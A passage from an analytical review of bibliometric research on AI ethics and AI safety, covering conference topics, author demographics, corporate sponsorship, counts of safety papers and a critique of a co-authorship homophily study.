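| Agnostic, AIES | 70% | 61% | 39% | 34% |
| Agnostic, FAccT | 12% | 32% | 28% | 22% |

Over the four years, 52 percent of the papers were concrete, 40 percent were agnostic and 31 percent dealt with unequal effects only weakly. Of the papers that made unequal effects their main subject, 89 percent named the affected groups, compared with just over a third of those that dealt with unequal effects weakly. Authors mentioned race and gender far more often than any other characteristic.

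For the two conferences together, the agnostic share fell from 61 percent in 2018 to 29 percent in 2021, which Birhane and colleagues cautiously welcome as the possible start of a trend. But part of the fall came from a change in the mix of papers. The 2018 corpus had only 16 FAccT papers and about 80 from AIES, while in 2021 the two were much closer in size. If the 2018 papers had been split between the conferences as they were in 2021, the 2018 agnostic share would have been about 44 percent, and the fall about 15 points instead of 32. All of that remaining fall came from AIES. FAccT's share rose, though its 2018 figure is based on only two agnostic papers.

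The annotators agreed very closely, with a Cohen's kappa above 0.9 on all three measures (1 is perfect agreement). This shows that they applied the rules consistently, but not that the rules measure quality. Birhane and colleagues believe that research on power and oppression is the most promising kind of AI ethics, and their scheme reflects this. A proof that two definitions of fairness can't both hold would probably count as abstract, even if it helped an agency choose between them. One paper they marked as inadequate describes a project with the Los Angeles City Attorney's office to predict who would be arrested again, so that social services could help them. They faulted it for barely considering how these people experience the justice system. Other readers might categorize it differently. Birhane and colleagues also say that some papers, such as one on China's social credit system, fitted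 the scheme badly.

Their case study of COMPAS, a risk-scoring tool, needs fewer assumptions. The news organisation ProPublica published an investigation of the tool in 2016, which became one of the works the conference papers cited most. Many of the papers used the data to make predictions of reoffending fairer. Most did not discuss why police arrest people in some communities more often, or whether a better prediction tool would help those communities. Heavy use of a few datasets can therefore narrow the questions researchers ask as well as the populations they study.

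### Who writes the papers

Acuna and Liang (2021), in *Are AI ethics conferences different and more diverse*, compared 381 FAccT and AIES papers from 2018 to 2020 with 14,179 papers from ten large computer science conferences, including NeurIPS, ICML and AAAI.

| Authors | FAccT and AIES | Computer science conferences |
|---|---|---|
| At institutions in the United States | 74% | 42% |
| At institutions in the United Kingdom | 9% | 4% |
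| At institutions in China | under 1% | 19% |
| Main field is AI or computer science | 70% | 88% |
| Estimated to be men | 68% | 79% |
| Estimated to be white | 52% | 37% |
| Estimated to be Black | 3.4% | 2.7% |

FAccT and AIES had authors from a wider range of disciplines but fewer countries. Almost none were from China, although China ranked high in the broad database searches. This supports the view that Chinese researchers work on topics such as privacy and security but publish elsewhere.

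Acuna and Liang were surprised that the ethics conferences had a larger share of white authors than the computer science conferences. Geography may explain much of the difference. If no authors at Chinese institutions were white, then about 46 percent of the other authors at the computer science conferences were, which reduces the gap from 15 percentage points to 6.

The estimates of gender and race are rough because a language model guessed both from authors' names. Many Black and white Americans have the same surnames, so the figures for Black authors are especially doubtful. For *Blooming in Muddy Waters*, Tafesse spent a year studying the experiences of Black, Indigenous and other attendees of colour at three AI ethics conferences. She concluded that scholars of colour had done much to set the field's research agenda but remained underrepresented at its conferences.

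A quarter of the authors at FAccT and AIES had also published at the computer science conferences, but only 0.92 percent of computer science authors had published at FAccT or AIES. Much of this difference is due to size, since the computer science conferences had 37 times as many papers, so it is not good evidence that computer scientists avoid the ethics conferences.

### Company money and company authors

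*Confronting Power and Corporate Capture at the FAccT Conference* (Young, Katell and Krafft, 2022) argues that technology companies use FAccT to certify their commitment to ethics. Six of the eleven sponsors it lists for 2021 were technology companies or their research arms: DeepMind, Facebook AI, Twitter, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI. At least nine members of the steering committee worked for technology firms. The executive committee included at least one person from a technology firm but nobody from a civil rights or activist organisation.

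Their main example is a 2021 FAccT paper on Pymetrics, a company that sells software for screening job applicants. Researchers at Northeastern University audited the software. Pymetrics paid for the audit and set its scope, and four of the paper's eight authors worked for the company, including its chief executive. The auditors found that the software met the four-fifths rule in American employment guidelines. Under this rule, if 50 percent of applicants from the most successful group pass, at least 40 percent of every other group should pass too.

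Young and colleagues accept that the auditors disclosed the funding and the limits on their work in the published paper. They object that reviewers, who didn't know the authors' names, may not have seen these disclosures, and that the four-fifths rule is a very narrow test of fairness. They also doubt that the auditors would have submitted the paper if the software had failed, which is a reasonable suspicion, but they have no evidence for it. Without the company's cooperation, the auditors could not have seen the source code.

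Young and colleagues' argument is weak where they write that Pymetrics used the paper's acceptance at FAccT to market its software as independently audited. The company page they cite is from May 2020, the year before the paper appeared, so the claim on that page can't have depended on the acceptance.

A case study can show that FAccT's rules allowed a conflict of interest, but not how common such conflicts are or whether they change results. In medicine, many reviews have found that company-funded trials favour the sponsor's product more often than trials without company funding. Young and colleagues rely on these reviews, and nobody seems to have made a similar comparison for FAccT papers. Doing so has become easier because the conference began publishing more detailed funding disclosures in 2022.

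Acuna and Liang found that Google, IBM and Microsoft together accounted for 11 percent of authorships at the ethics conferences and 6 percent at the computer science ones. *The Narrow Depth and Breadth of Corporate Responsible AI Research* (2024) examines 851 papers from responsible AI conferences between 2018 and 2022, and describes industry's participation as comparatively limited. Both can be true if a few large companies publish a lot and most others publish nothing. Neither count includes sponsorship or committee seats, which are a large part of what Young and colleagues object to.

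### A wider scope, and the years after 2022

The criticism of narrow topics fits the early proceedings best. By 2021 accountability, law and social science had all grown at FAccT, and AIES papers had become more concrete. *A Systematic Literature Review on Equity and Technology in HCI and Fairness* (2025) found 61 papers on equity at conferences that specialise in fairness, 40 of them at FAccT and all from 2020 or later. Some of that growth reflects larger conferences and the new popularity of the word "equity", but equity papers often cover what different groups need, which a comparison of error rates leaves out.

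Some of this research has also reached patents and public code repositories. In *The Impact of Responsible AI Research on Innovation and Development*, Septiandri, Constantinides and Quercia (2024) tracked 1,747 responsible AI papers, including FAccT and AIES papers, and found that only a small, highly cited subset did so. Those papers took about a year to reach code repositories and up to eight years to reach patents. The total of 1,747 doesn't measure the size of the field, because the researchers scored 174,705 papers by how closely their abstracts matched a set of keywords and kept the top 1 percent.

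Much less is known about the newer proceedings. *Quo Vadis, HCOMP?* (2025) lists 657 FAccT papers up to 2024, almost three times as many as Laufer and colleagues coded. No one appears to have repeated their hand coding, or the analysis of participants' countries, for the proceedings of 2023 to 2026. The AI Index covers some of these years, but its keyword search missed about a third of FAccT papers. The figures of 69 percent for fairness and 84 percent for Western participants therefore describe earlier proceedings and may not hold today.

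In 2024, FAccT's programme chairs recommended that authors include a positionality statement, a passage on how their background might affect their research. For *Disclosure without Engagement*, Schroeder, Pareek and Barocas (2025) read all such statements from 2018 to 2024 and found that their number rose sharply in 2024. Many authors listed aspects of their identity without discussing how these affected the work. The researchers also noted that authors reflected little on the effects of working for a company, the kind of influence that most worries the conference's critics.

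*Taking Stock at FAccT* (Dudy, Simson and Long, 2026) provides the most recent evidence on members' opinions. It reports on an online poll, run in the summer of 2025, in which participants could vote on short statements about the conference and add their own. The poll drew 128 people and produced 59 usable statements. As in the earlier questionnaire, people chose whether to take part, and the number who did was equal to about 6.5 percent of the membership of FAccT's main online channel. Statements added late received fewer votes because only nine people came back to vote again.

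The complaints had changed little since the survey by Laufer and colleagues. Participants recognised that FAccT still leaned towards the United States and the West, and 71 percent supported local meetings for people who can't get a visa. A majority thought the conference was good at respectful exchange between disciplines. They disagreed on how much company funding or presence was acceptable. A proposal to cut sponsorship to a minimum by ending financial support for attendees received 72 percent of votes against and 3 percent in favour. Dudy and colleagues found broad support for making attendance affordable, which company sponsorship helps to pay for.

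## How much AI safety research there is by the same kinds of count

AI safety has no long-running conference like FAccT or AIES whose proceedings could represent the field, so researchers measuring its size have to pick its papers out of AI research as a whole. They have counted about 45,000 papers using a trained classifier, 2,328 using a large language model and 29,858 using a map of citations. Each total includes a different share of AI ethics research.

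### ETO's broad count

ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* (2025) estimates that researchers published about 45,000 AI safety articles in English between 2018 and 2023. Yearly output grew by 312 percent over that period, or 33 percent a year compounded, doubling about every two and a half years. The average safety article had 28 citations, compared with 16 for AI articles in general.

Safety made up about 2 percent of all AI research in those years. The previous edition, ETO's *The state of global AI safety research*, gave the same figure for 2017 to 2022, but both figures are six-year averages, so they don't show how the share changed within each period. According to ETO's *The state of global AI research*, AI research as a whole grew by 121 percent between 2017 and 2022, while safety research grew by 315 percent, so safety's share nearly doubled. The American count and share in the latest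 ETO table imply a world total of about 56,000 safety articles for 2019 to 2024. The same calculation with ETO's figures for all AI research gives about 1.87 million articles, which would put safety's share at about 3 percent rather than 2.

These estimates depend on the classifier, and the people who labelled articles to train it often disagreed. ETO staff labelled 2,806 articles by hand, and other CSET researchers independently labelled 256 of them. The two sets of labels matched for 75 percent of those 256 articles, compared with about half if both groups had labelled at random.

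ETO's *Documentation* gives the classifier's precision as 73.1 percent and its recall as 79.8 percent. If those rates held for all 45,000 articles, about 12,000 would not be about safety, and the classifier would have missed about 8,000 articles that are. These errors would largely cancel out, leaving a true total of about 41,000. Actual precision may be lower, because ETO took some of its labelled articles from safety-related conferences and workshops, where safety papers are much more common than in AI research generally.

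ETO's definition of safety covers technical work on bias, fairness and explainability, but little privacy research. It also includes training for people who develop or use AI, but not most public policy research or indirect social effects, such as whether widespread AI use could destabilise governments. The first edition highlighted five themes, two of which, algorithmic fairness and gender bias, are clearly ethics topics. Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* reported that some people in the safety field criticised this wider use of the term, while others praised it.

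### Countries and organisations

This table shows the five countries with the most safety articles. The last column gives each country's safety articles as a share of all its AI articles in ETO's data.

| Country | Safety articles, 2019–2024 | Growth | Share of world total | Safety as a share of the country's AI research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11,829 | 66% | 21% | 4.5% |
| China | 6,772 | 365% | 12% | 1.5% |
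| Germany | 2,588 | 139% | 5% | 3.9% |
| United Kingdom | 2,471 | 119% | 4% | 3.2% |
| India | 2,327 | 1,481% | 4% | 1.2% |

Safety's share of AI research is three times as large in the United States as in China, although China publishes far more AI articles overall. The data contain few articles from China-based journals, and ETO counts only those with an English title or abstract, so the Chinese figures cover only part of the country's research.

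Carnegie Mellon University has the most articles of any organisation (646), followed by Tsinghua University (588) and the Chinese Academy of Sciences (494). Among the most-cited 10 percent of articles in each year, Tsinghua is first with 145 and Carnegie Mellon second with 126. Google has fewer articles (363), but they average about 200 citations each, more than twice Carnegie Mellon's average. ETO does not merge the divisions of a company, such as Google Research and Google Cloud, so company totals may be too low.

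### Why the American share fell

The American share of safety research has almost halved across the three editions of ETO's figures.

| | 2017–2022 | 2018–2023 | 2019–2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety articles | about 30,000 | about 45,000 | about 56,000 |
| American share | 40% | 30% | 21% |
| American articles | about 12,000 | about 13,500 | 11,829 |
| Chinese share | 12% | 12% | 12% |
| American share of most cited articles | 58% | 44% | 30% |

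Part of the fall in the US share of safety research is real, since American output grew by 66 percent between 2019 and 2024 while output in each of the other nine leading countries more than doubled. The US share of all AI research also fell, from 18 percent in the first edition to 14 percent in the latest. If the US share of safety research had fallen in the same proportion, it would now be about 31 percent.

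Changes in the data must explain some of the remaining ten points. Between the last two editions, ETO dropped 2018 and added 2024, but the number of American articles fell by about 1,700. If American output is growing, the change of years alone would have raised that number.

ETO's *Announcing MAC and Tool Updates* describes two changes to the database behind these figures. A new system for matching authors to institutions added more than 3.5 million country affiliations but lowered some counts by correcting errors. ETO also stopped using Web of Science, which removed about 7 percent of publications. ETO found that this loss was fairly even across regions and fields, so the new matching system is the more likely cause of the lower American count. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* confirms that the figures for 2019 to 2024 are based on the new affiliation data.

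Missing affiliations also lower the percentage. Under the counting rules in ETO's *Documentation* of its Research Almanac, an article with no known country is included in the world total but not in any country's count. China's share stayed at 12 percent in all three editions, and Europe's slipped from 19 to 18 percent between the first two. Those shares should have risen if other countries had simply overtaken the United States.

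In the latest data, the top ten countries account for at most 57 percent of AI safety articles, compared with about 70 percent for the top ten in AI overall. The gap is probably due to many safety articles having no recorded country, since smaller countries are unlikely to be that much more active in safety than in the rest of AI. These articles may be preprints, which often enter databases without affiliations. The American share is therefore probably higher than 21 percent. To find out how much of the fall is real, ETO would need to apply the new affiliation data to the earlier years.

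### Safety papers at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS

A 2026 count of papers at three leading machine learning conferences uses a much narrower definition of safety. A language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, read the titles and abstracts of all 55,794 papers accepted at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS since 2019. It sorted them into four classes:

- AI safety, meaning the risks of the most advanced systems and of systems that pursue unintended goals
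- truthfulness, reliability and explainability
- ethics and fairness
- general capabilities

The model classified 2,328 papers (4.2 percent) as safety research. Because fairness and explainability have their own classes, this total includes almost none of the ethics topics in ETO's count. The closest to those topics are 26 papers on policy and governance and two on the welfare of AI systems.

| Year | Safety papers | All accepted papers | Safety's share |
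|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 0.3% |
| 2020 | 26 | 3,669 | 0.7% |
| 2021 | 31 | 4,674 | 0.7% |
| 2022 | 48 | 4,998 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1% |
| 2026 | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3% |

The 2026 figures don't include NeurIPS, so the paper count for that year is incomplete. The share is still comparable because it is similar at all three conferences.

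Safety's share grew 25-fold between 2019 and 2026, but the 2019 share is based on only nine papers. If the model wrongly accepted two papers in every thousand, about five of those nine would be mistakes, compared with about 24 of the 999 in 2026. The researchers published their instructions to the model and its reasoning for each paper, but did not report a measured error rate. The fourfold rise in share between 2023 and 2025 is a more reliable measure of growth.

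The definition also makes the early numbers very low. Research on attacks that fool AI systems was already common in 2019, when the AI Index found 162 security and safety papers at its six conferences, so the model must have excluded most of that work. It was used to find papers on concerns that became prominent with large language models. Some of the growth therefore comes from researchers taking up these newer problems rather than from an overall increase in work on making AI reliable.

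*Whose Safety?* (2026), a study of how AI safety research treats racial harm, found almost the same trend. It covers three ethics venues as well as mainstream AI conferences.

| Share of accepted papers | 2020 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety, three conferences | 0.7% | 1.5% | 4.2% | 6.1% |
| Safety, *Whose Safety?* | 0.5% | 1.5% | 4.0% | 6.4% |

This agreement makes it unlikely that the 2024 surge came from a quirk of one classifier. It doesn't show that either definition is correct, and the two studies probably count many of the same papers.

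*Whose Safety?* also counts ethics papers, so the two fields can be compared directly. Ethics papers increased from 318 in 2020 to 1,213 in 2025, but remained between 5 and 7 percent of accepted papers. Safety overtook ethics in 2025, with 1,282 papers. The gap was much wider at mainstream conferences, with 1,255 safety papers and 836 ethics papers. Only 63 safety papers from the whole period appeared at the three ethics venues. Research on racial harm remained concentrated at those venues. Only 30 of the 3,307 safety and ethics papers at the study's four machine learning conferences focused on race.

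### The subjects of the conference papers

In the three-conference count, the model assigned each safety paper to one of 17 subfields. Six of these subfields account for almost 90% of the papers.

| Subfield | What it studies | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | how a model reaches its outputs | 657 | 28% |
| Alignment training | training models to behave as people intend | 457 | 20% |
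| Adversarial robustness | resistance to inputs designed to cause errors | 298 | 13% |
| Red-teaming | attacking a model to find its weaknesses | 286 | 12% |
| Safeguards | barriers against harmful use or output | 199 | 9% |
| Scalable oversight | supervising AI on work people can't easily check | 164 | 7% |

Adversarial robustness was the largest subfield from 2020 to 2022, and interpretability overtook it in 2023. Papers on tests for dangerous capabilities (55) and on scheming and deception (34) grew from almost none.

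Some well-known safety topics barely appear. The model assigned nine papers to control, which aims to keep an AI system from causing harm even if it is trying to, and five to "model organisms", which are models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave in order to study them. These numbers are low partly because each paper could have only one subfield, so a control paper mainly about monitoring may have gone under monitoring. Safety researchers also publish much of their work as preprints, workshop papers, reports and blog posts, which this count excludes. The count is therefore a better measure of how far safety has entered mainstream machine learning than of the size of the field.

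*I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* covers more of the preprints. Its author began with about 350 safety papers, collected roughly 8,000 others that cited at least three of them, and had Anthropic's Claude models read those that looked relevant. The database has close to 4,000 papers. This method over-represents subjects in the starting set and misses work outside the usual citation system. Even with these limitations, the total is less than a tenth of ETO's, which shows that much of the broad count falls outside what people in the safety community would look for.

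### Safety organisations and funders

The researchers searched the full texts of the conference papers for names from a list of safety organisations, fellowship programmes and funders, to see which of them had supported or produced the work. A language model checked whether each match was an affiliation, an acknowledgement or only a mention. About 600 of the roughly 2,300 papers with available texts had a confirmed connection to at least one name on the list.

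MATS, a programme that pairs new safety researchers with mentors, led 48 papers. The Montreal research institute Mila led 46 and Google DeepMind 42. Mila's total is probably too high, because it includes some papers that its members only co-wrote or mentored. The method was stricter with companies. When any affiliation counts, Google DeepMind comes first with 107 papers, followed by OpenAI with 74 and Anthropic with 51.

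Philanthropic funding is much more concentrated. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy appears in the acknowledgements of 120 papers, compared with ten for the Long-Term Future Fund and eight for the Future of Life Institute. These are counts of acknowledgements, not money, so a small travel grant counts as much as a laboratory's entire budget.

The share of papers with a tracked organisation or funder behind them fell from 56 percent in 2019 (five of nine) to 16 percent in 2026 (150 of 954). Nine papers are too few for a reliable starting point. If the researchers used the same test for the total of about 600, about a third of the papers from 2019 to 2025 had such backing, and the share in 2026 was about half that.

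These organisations' share fell because their papers increased 30-fold while papers from everyone else increased 200-fold. A fixed list misses new organisations, which could exaggerate the fall, although the researchers estimate they missed only about 10 percent of affiliations. Most of the growth therefore seems to come from university and company researchers with no formal link to the dedicated safety community.

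### Trustworthy AI in clusters of citations

The first two counts are based on the contents of each paper's title and abstract. In *Who Cares About Trust?*, Toney and Probasco (2023) instead looked for groups of papers that cite one another. They started from CSET's map of science, which uses citations to sort papers from all disciplines into more than 120,000 clusters. A paper must cite or be cited by at least one other paper to be placed in a cluster.

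They then searched AI papers from 2010 to 2021 for 13 terms that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology associates with trustworthy AI, such as "fairness", "privacy", "safety" and "robustness". The search found 322,209 papers, 14 percent of all the AI papers in the database. Finally, they kept the 18 clusters in which at least 25 percent of papers contained one of the terms. The following table groups these clusters by subject.

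| Subject | Clusters | Papers containing a search term |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks on AI systems, including face and iris recognition | 6 | 25–50% |
| Privacy of images, speech and other data | 3 | 27–38% |
| Testing, uncertainty and watermarking of neural networks | 3 | 27–50% |
| Explainability | 2 | 34–52% |
| Fairness and gender bias | 2 | 30–43% |
| Federated learning | 1 | 33% |
| Robot security | 1 | 28% |

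Federated learning trains a shared model without collecting everyone's data in one place, so much of the research on it concerns privacy.

A keyword search would include a paper on using AI to check whether cyclists wear helmets, because its abstract mentions safety. That paper probably cites other work on image recognition, so it would fall into a different cluster. A paper on fooling image classifiers may contain none of the 13 terms but still belong to a cluster on adversarial attacks because of the work it cites. Even in the cluster where the terms are most common, 48 percent of papers use none of them.

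Clusters also help with words that have several meanings. A companion CSET study of the keywords found that researchers were evenly split between using "bias" for unfair discrimination and for a technical component of an algorithm. Citations usually separate these uses, because papers on gender stereotypes in language models and papers on statistical estimation cite different work. Toney and Probasco checked the titles of the central papers in all 18 clusters and judged them relevant, including those in clusters where the most common term was "security" or "safety". They did not check every paper, and acknowledge that some may not be explicitly about trustworthy AI.

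The method works less well for topics spread across many fields. Papers mentioning reliability appeared in 15,103 clusters, compared with 958 for fairness and 608 for accountability. If a few doctors, lawyers and engineers each write about accountability within their own literature, their clusters may all fall short of 25 percent. Neither accountability nor transparency is the most common term in any of the 18 clusters. A threshold lower than 25 percent would have admitted more clusters.

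The clusters cover the ethics topics of fairness, gender bias and explainability and, unlike ETO's safety count, include a large amount of privacy research. No cluster is mainly about alignment, which was not among the search terms. The ten papers cited most by papers in the clusters are all about explainability, adversarial attacks or federated learning. The most cited is the paper on explaining individual predictions that also ranks first in the explainability community around FAccT. None of the ten is about fairness, but this may only be because fairness researchers publish fewer papers and so produce fewer citations.

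ETO's *Who cares about trust?* counted 29,858 articles in the 18 clusters over five years, and noted that ETO's classifier had found about 30,000 AI safety articles over a similar period. The totals are similar largely by coincidence, since most of the privacy articles in the clusters would fall outside ETO's definition of safety, while the classifier could include safety articles from any cluster or outside all of them.

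## Who writes papers with whom across AI ethics and AI safety

*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) maps co-authorship in the two fields at twelve conferences. The final version appeared in July 2026 in the proceedings of a conference held by the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. It describes a deep division, in which more than 80 percent of collaborations stay within one field and a few well-connected people account for most of the links between the two. The division is real, but several of the paper's figures exaggerate it.

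### From 102,329 papers to 6,442

The corpus covers 2020 to 2025. It includes four machine learning conferences and five language processing venues, as well as FAccT, AIES and SaTML (a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning). NeurIPS and ICML are missing for 2025 because the databases didn't yet have their proceedings.

Roytburg and Miller compiled 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords from surveys of each field, and two graduate researchers reviewed the lists. The safety list includes "reward hacking", "jailbreaking" and "interpretability", but also the everyday words "testing" and "validation". The ethics list includes "algorithmic bias", "hate speech", "copyright" and "transparency". Roytburg and Miller then used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to classify whether each matching paper's main topic was AI ethics or AI safety, based on its title and abstract.

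| Venue | All papers | After keyword search | After language model | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language processing venues | 52,604 | 6,174 | 2,156 | 4% |
| NeurIPS | 15,407 | 1,970 | 1,038 | 7% |
| AAAI | 14,137 | 1,022 | 779 | 6% |
| ICLR | 10,599 | 613 | 602 | 6% |
| ICML | 7,979 | 449 | 406 | 5% |
| FAccT | 890 | 843 | 814 | 91% |
| AIES | 583 | 560 | 535 | 92% |
| SaTML | 130 | 115 | 112 | 86% |
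| Published total | 102,329 | 11,831 | 6,442 | 6% |

(The keyword column adds up to 11,746, which is 85 short of the published total.)

According to Roytburg and Miller, the number of papers per year in the final corpus rose from 510 in 2020 to 1,871 in 2024, an average increase of about 38 percent a year.

The keywords were tested on 75 safety papers, 75 ethics papers and 75 unrelated papers from NeurIPS. The search found 91 percent of the safety papers and 80 percent of the ethics papers, but the false positive rates were 41 and 56 percent. If those rates applied to unrelated papers, more than half of all NeurIPS papers should have passed the search. Only 13 percent did, so the test and the final search must have worked differently.

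The language model performed better. Two people checked 120 of its decisions; one agreed with it on 109 and the other on 113. They agreed with each other on 111, or 92.5 percent. This is the plain rate of agreement, although Roytburg and Miller report it as Cohen's kappa, which would be lower because it subtracts agreement expected by chance.

The model's safety category covers much more than concern about advanced AI. *Whose Safety?* compared the model's labels with its own for 4,317 papers that appear in both corpora. Its labels matched 81 percent of the model's ethics labels but only 27 percent of its safety labels. Most of the other safety papers were under reliability and explainability (31 percent) or general machine learning (32 percent) in *Whose Safety?*. Much of this disagreement comes from definitions, since Roytburg and Miller count robustness and all explainability as safety.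 Many "safety" authors in their network therefore study ordinary model reliability and may have no part in the public dispute between the two communities.

### How authors get their labels

Roytburg and Miller scored each paper by dividing its number of safety keyword matches by its total number of matches, so a paper with three safety matches and one ethics match scores 0.75. A paper is "pure" safety if it scores 1, pure ethics if it scores 0, and mixed otherwise. They scored each author the same way, using all of that author's papers together.

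| | Pure safety | Pure ethics | Mixed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | 2,874 (45%) | 2,959 (46%) | 609 (9%) | 6,442 |
| All authors | 9,634 (47%) | 7,264 (35%) | 3,792 (18%) | 20,690 |
| Authors with two or more papers | 1,233 (27%) | 1,003 (22%) | 2,328 (51%) | 4,564 |

The author network contains only the 4,564 people with at least two papers, because the researchers thought it would otherwise be too sparse to analyse. More than half of these people are mixed, which is surprising for two supposedly separate fields.

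The "mixed" label exaggerates how many people work in both fields. Someone with ten safety papers counts as mixed if one of them contains a single ethics keyword. Among authors with only one paper, 9 percent are mixed, about the same as the share of papers that are mixed. The share of mixed authors rises with the number of papers they have written because each additional paper is another chance to use a keyword from the other list.

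Researchers specialise to some degree, although 51 percent of those with several papers have used the vocabulary of both fields. If authors drew two papers at random from the corpus, 59 percent of them would have used both vocabularies, and the share would be even higher for authors with more papers.

### What the 83.1 percent measures

Roytburg and Miller measured homophily, the share of links that fall within a group. They report 83.1 percent for the author network and 71.2 percent for a network of papers, which links two papers if they share an author. They interpret the first figure as showing that four out of five collaborations are between people who work exclusively on safety or exclusively on ethics.

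That interpretation can't be right under the study's labelling rule, which counts a paper's keywords towards the score of everyone who wrote it. If a pure safety author and a pure ethics author had written a paper together, its keywords would have made at least one of them mixed. A network of only pure authors would therefore have 100 percent homophily. Since 16.9 percent of the links cross between the fields, the calculation must include mixed authors.

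The published rates show how many groups there were. Among links that involve a safety author, 73.5 percent join two safety authors. For ethics, the figure is 68.2 percent. This means that for every link between the fields there are 0.735/0.265 = 2.77 links within safety and 0.682/0.318 = 2.14 within ethics. The share of links within a field is then

(2.77 + 2.14) / (2.77 + 2.14 + 1) = 83.1 percent

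This matches the published figure exactly, so the calculation has only two groups, with none for mixed authors. Roytburg and Miller don't explain how they assigned mixed authors, but they probably put each one in the field that supplied more of that author's keywords. If so, someone with 51 percent safety keywords counts as a safety author, and a paper they write with someone at 49 percent counts as a collaboration between the fields. The 83.1 percent would then be based on a split between people who lean towards safety and people who lean towards ethics.

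### How much of the separation is due to chance

The 83.1 percent figure still needs a baseline for comparison. *Combinatorial Characterizations and Impossibilities for Higher-order Homophily*, a 2021 paper on measuring group mixing, gives an example from computer science papers with two to four authors. Men's homophily was 82.8 percent, only about four points above their 78.5 percent share of authors.

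For safety and ethics, the baseline is much lower, at about 50 percent of links within a field. That is the share expected if the 1,233 pure safety authors (55 percent) and 1,003 pure ethics authors (45 percent) paired at random (0.55² + 0.45²). Links between the fields make up 16.9 percent of the total, about a third of the 50 percent expected.

This baseline leaves out the mixed authors, who make up half the network, and assumes that both groups collaborate equally often. The link ratios above allow a check on both points. Safety authors account for 55 percent of all link ends, almost the same as their share of pure authors, so the baseline is still about 51 percent. The next table applies the same method to the other published rates.

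| Share of links within one field | Measured | Random pairing |
|---|---|---|
| Author network, all links | 83.1% | 51% |
| Author network, links involving safety | 73.5% | 38% |
| Author network, links involving ethics | 68.2% | 29% |
| Paper network, all links | 71.2% | 52% |
| Paper network, links involving safety | 46.5% | 25% |
| Paper network, links involving ethics | 61.6% | 43% |

Every measured rate is well above what random pairing would produce. Roytburg and Miller also compared their figures with two null models, one that shuffles the authors' labels and one that rewires the links between authors while keeping each author's number of links the same. Homophily was significantly higher in the real network than in either model.

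The main problem is that the authors' labels come from the same papers as the links between them, and neither null model deals with this. Co-authors tend to have the same label partly because a shared paper counts toward both of their labels. Suppose a coin toss decided whether each paper was about safety or ethics, and each author had three papers and took the majority label. Two authors who shared one paper would have the same label 62.5 percent of the time, and two who shared two papers would have the same label 75 percent of the time. Homophily would be well above 50 percent even though the labels were random and didn't reflect any real division between fields.

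Shuffling the authors' labels removes this effect, so the null model sets the baseline too low. The method works better for traits that don't depend on publications, such as race. *Edge interventions can mitigate demographic and prestige disparities* (2025) used it to show strong racial homophily in computer science co-authorship. For safety and ethics, a fairer test would shuffle the papers' labels and then recalculate each author's label.

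The paper network avoids this problem, because a paper's label comes from its own text and its links come from shared authors. In this network, 28.8 percent of links cross between the fields, about 60 percent of the 48 percent expected by chance. The division is still clear, but much weaker than in the author network. Roytburg and Miller attribute the difference to a few "bridge" authors who write for both communities. That is plausible, since someone with 20 papers creates 190 links between them, but the method of labeling authors probably explains part of it too.

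Large teams also make the null models less reliable. The rewiring model moves each link from a large team's paper separately, as if it were an independent decision to collaborate. *A Guide to Higher-Order Homophily* (Laber and Klein, 2026) gives an extreme example of the problem with breaking groups into pairs. In the example, every two-person group mixes classes, while two large groups each contain only one class. Breaking the large groups into pairs makes the network look neutral, which hides both patterns. Researchers could check for a similar problem here by calculating homophily separately for small and large teams.

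Roytburg and Miller don't compare this separation with the separation between any other pair of fields, so even a perfect baseline wouldn't show whether it is unusual. People who study different subjects generally write fewer papers together. Privacy and fairness researchers might be just as separate, even though both work in AI ethics.

### Do a few people hold the fields together?

Roytburg and Miller next looked at the shortest paths between safety and ethics authors, meaning the smallest number of co-authorship links needed to get from one to the other. The 1 percent of authors with the most co-authors, about 46 people, were on 58.0 percent of these paths. The top 5 percent were on 88.1 percent. (The abstract attributes this second result to 5 percent of "papers", but the data are about authors.)

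They conclude that contact between the fields is fragile because it depends on a few well-connected authors. To test this, they removed the best-connected authors in steps and recorded how many of the paths went through the remaining members of the original top groups.

| Authors removed | Top 1%, real network | Top 1%, shuffled labels | Top 1%, rewired links | Top 5%, real network | Top 5%, shuffled labels | Top 5%, rewired links |
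|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58.0% | 52.9% | 38.3% | 88.1% | 86.4% | 77.0% |
| 50 | 13.2% | 14.1% | 3.6% | 84.9% | 82.5% | 63.4% |
| 100 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 81.8% | 77.5% | 44.2% |
| 150 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 64.3% | 59.8% | 28.9% |
| 200 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 50.8% | 47.5% | 18.3% |

With shuffled labels, a "safety–ethics" path connects two arbitrary people in the same network, and 52.9 percent of those paths also go through the top 1 percent of authors. The actual division between the fields therefore adds only about 5 percentage points to the 58 percent, and less than 2 points for the top 5 percent of authors. The whole network depends on well-connected people, and paths within each field probably depend on them almost as much as paths between the fields.

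The comparison with rewired links is more informative about the network in general. Having many co-authors would by itself put the top 1 percent on 38.3 percent of paths. The actual figure is 52.9 percent, and the difference of about 15 points comes from how collaborations are arranged, for example when the head of a laboratory connects groups that otherwise never work together.

Such concentration is normal in science. Newman's *Who is the best connected scientist?* studied co-authorship in physics, biomedicine and computer science from 1995 to 1999. In the physics archive, on average 64 percent of a scientist's shortest paths to everyone else went through a single collaborator, and another 17 percent went through the next one. Scientists in a field with no comparable split therefore also rely on a few people for most of their connections, although this measure differs from the share of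 paths through the top 1 percent.

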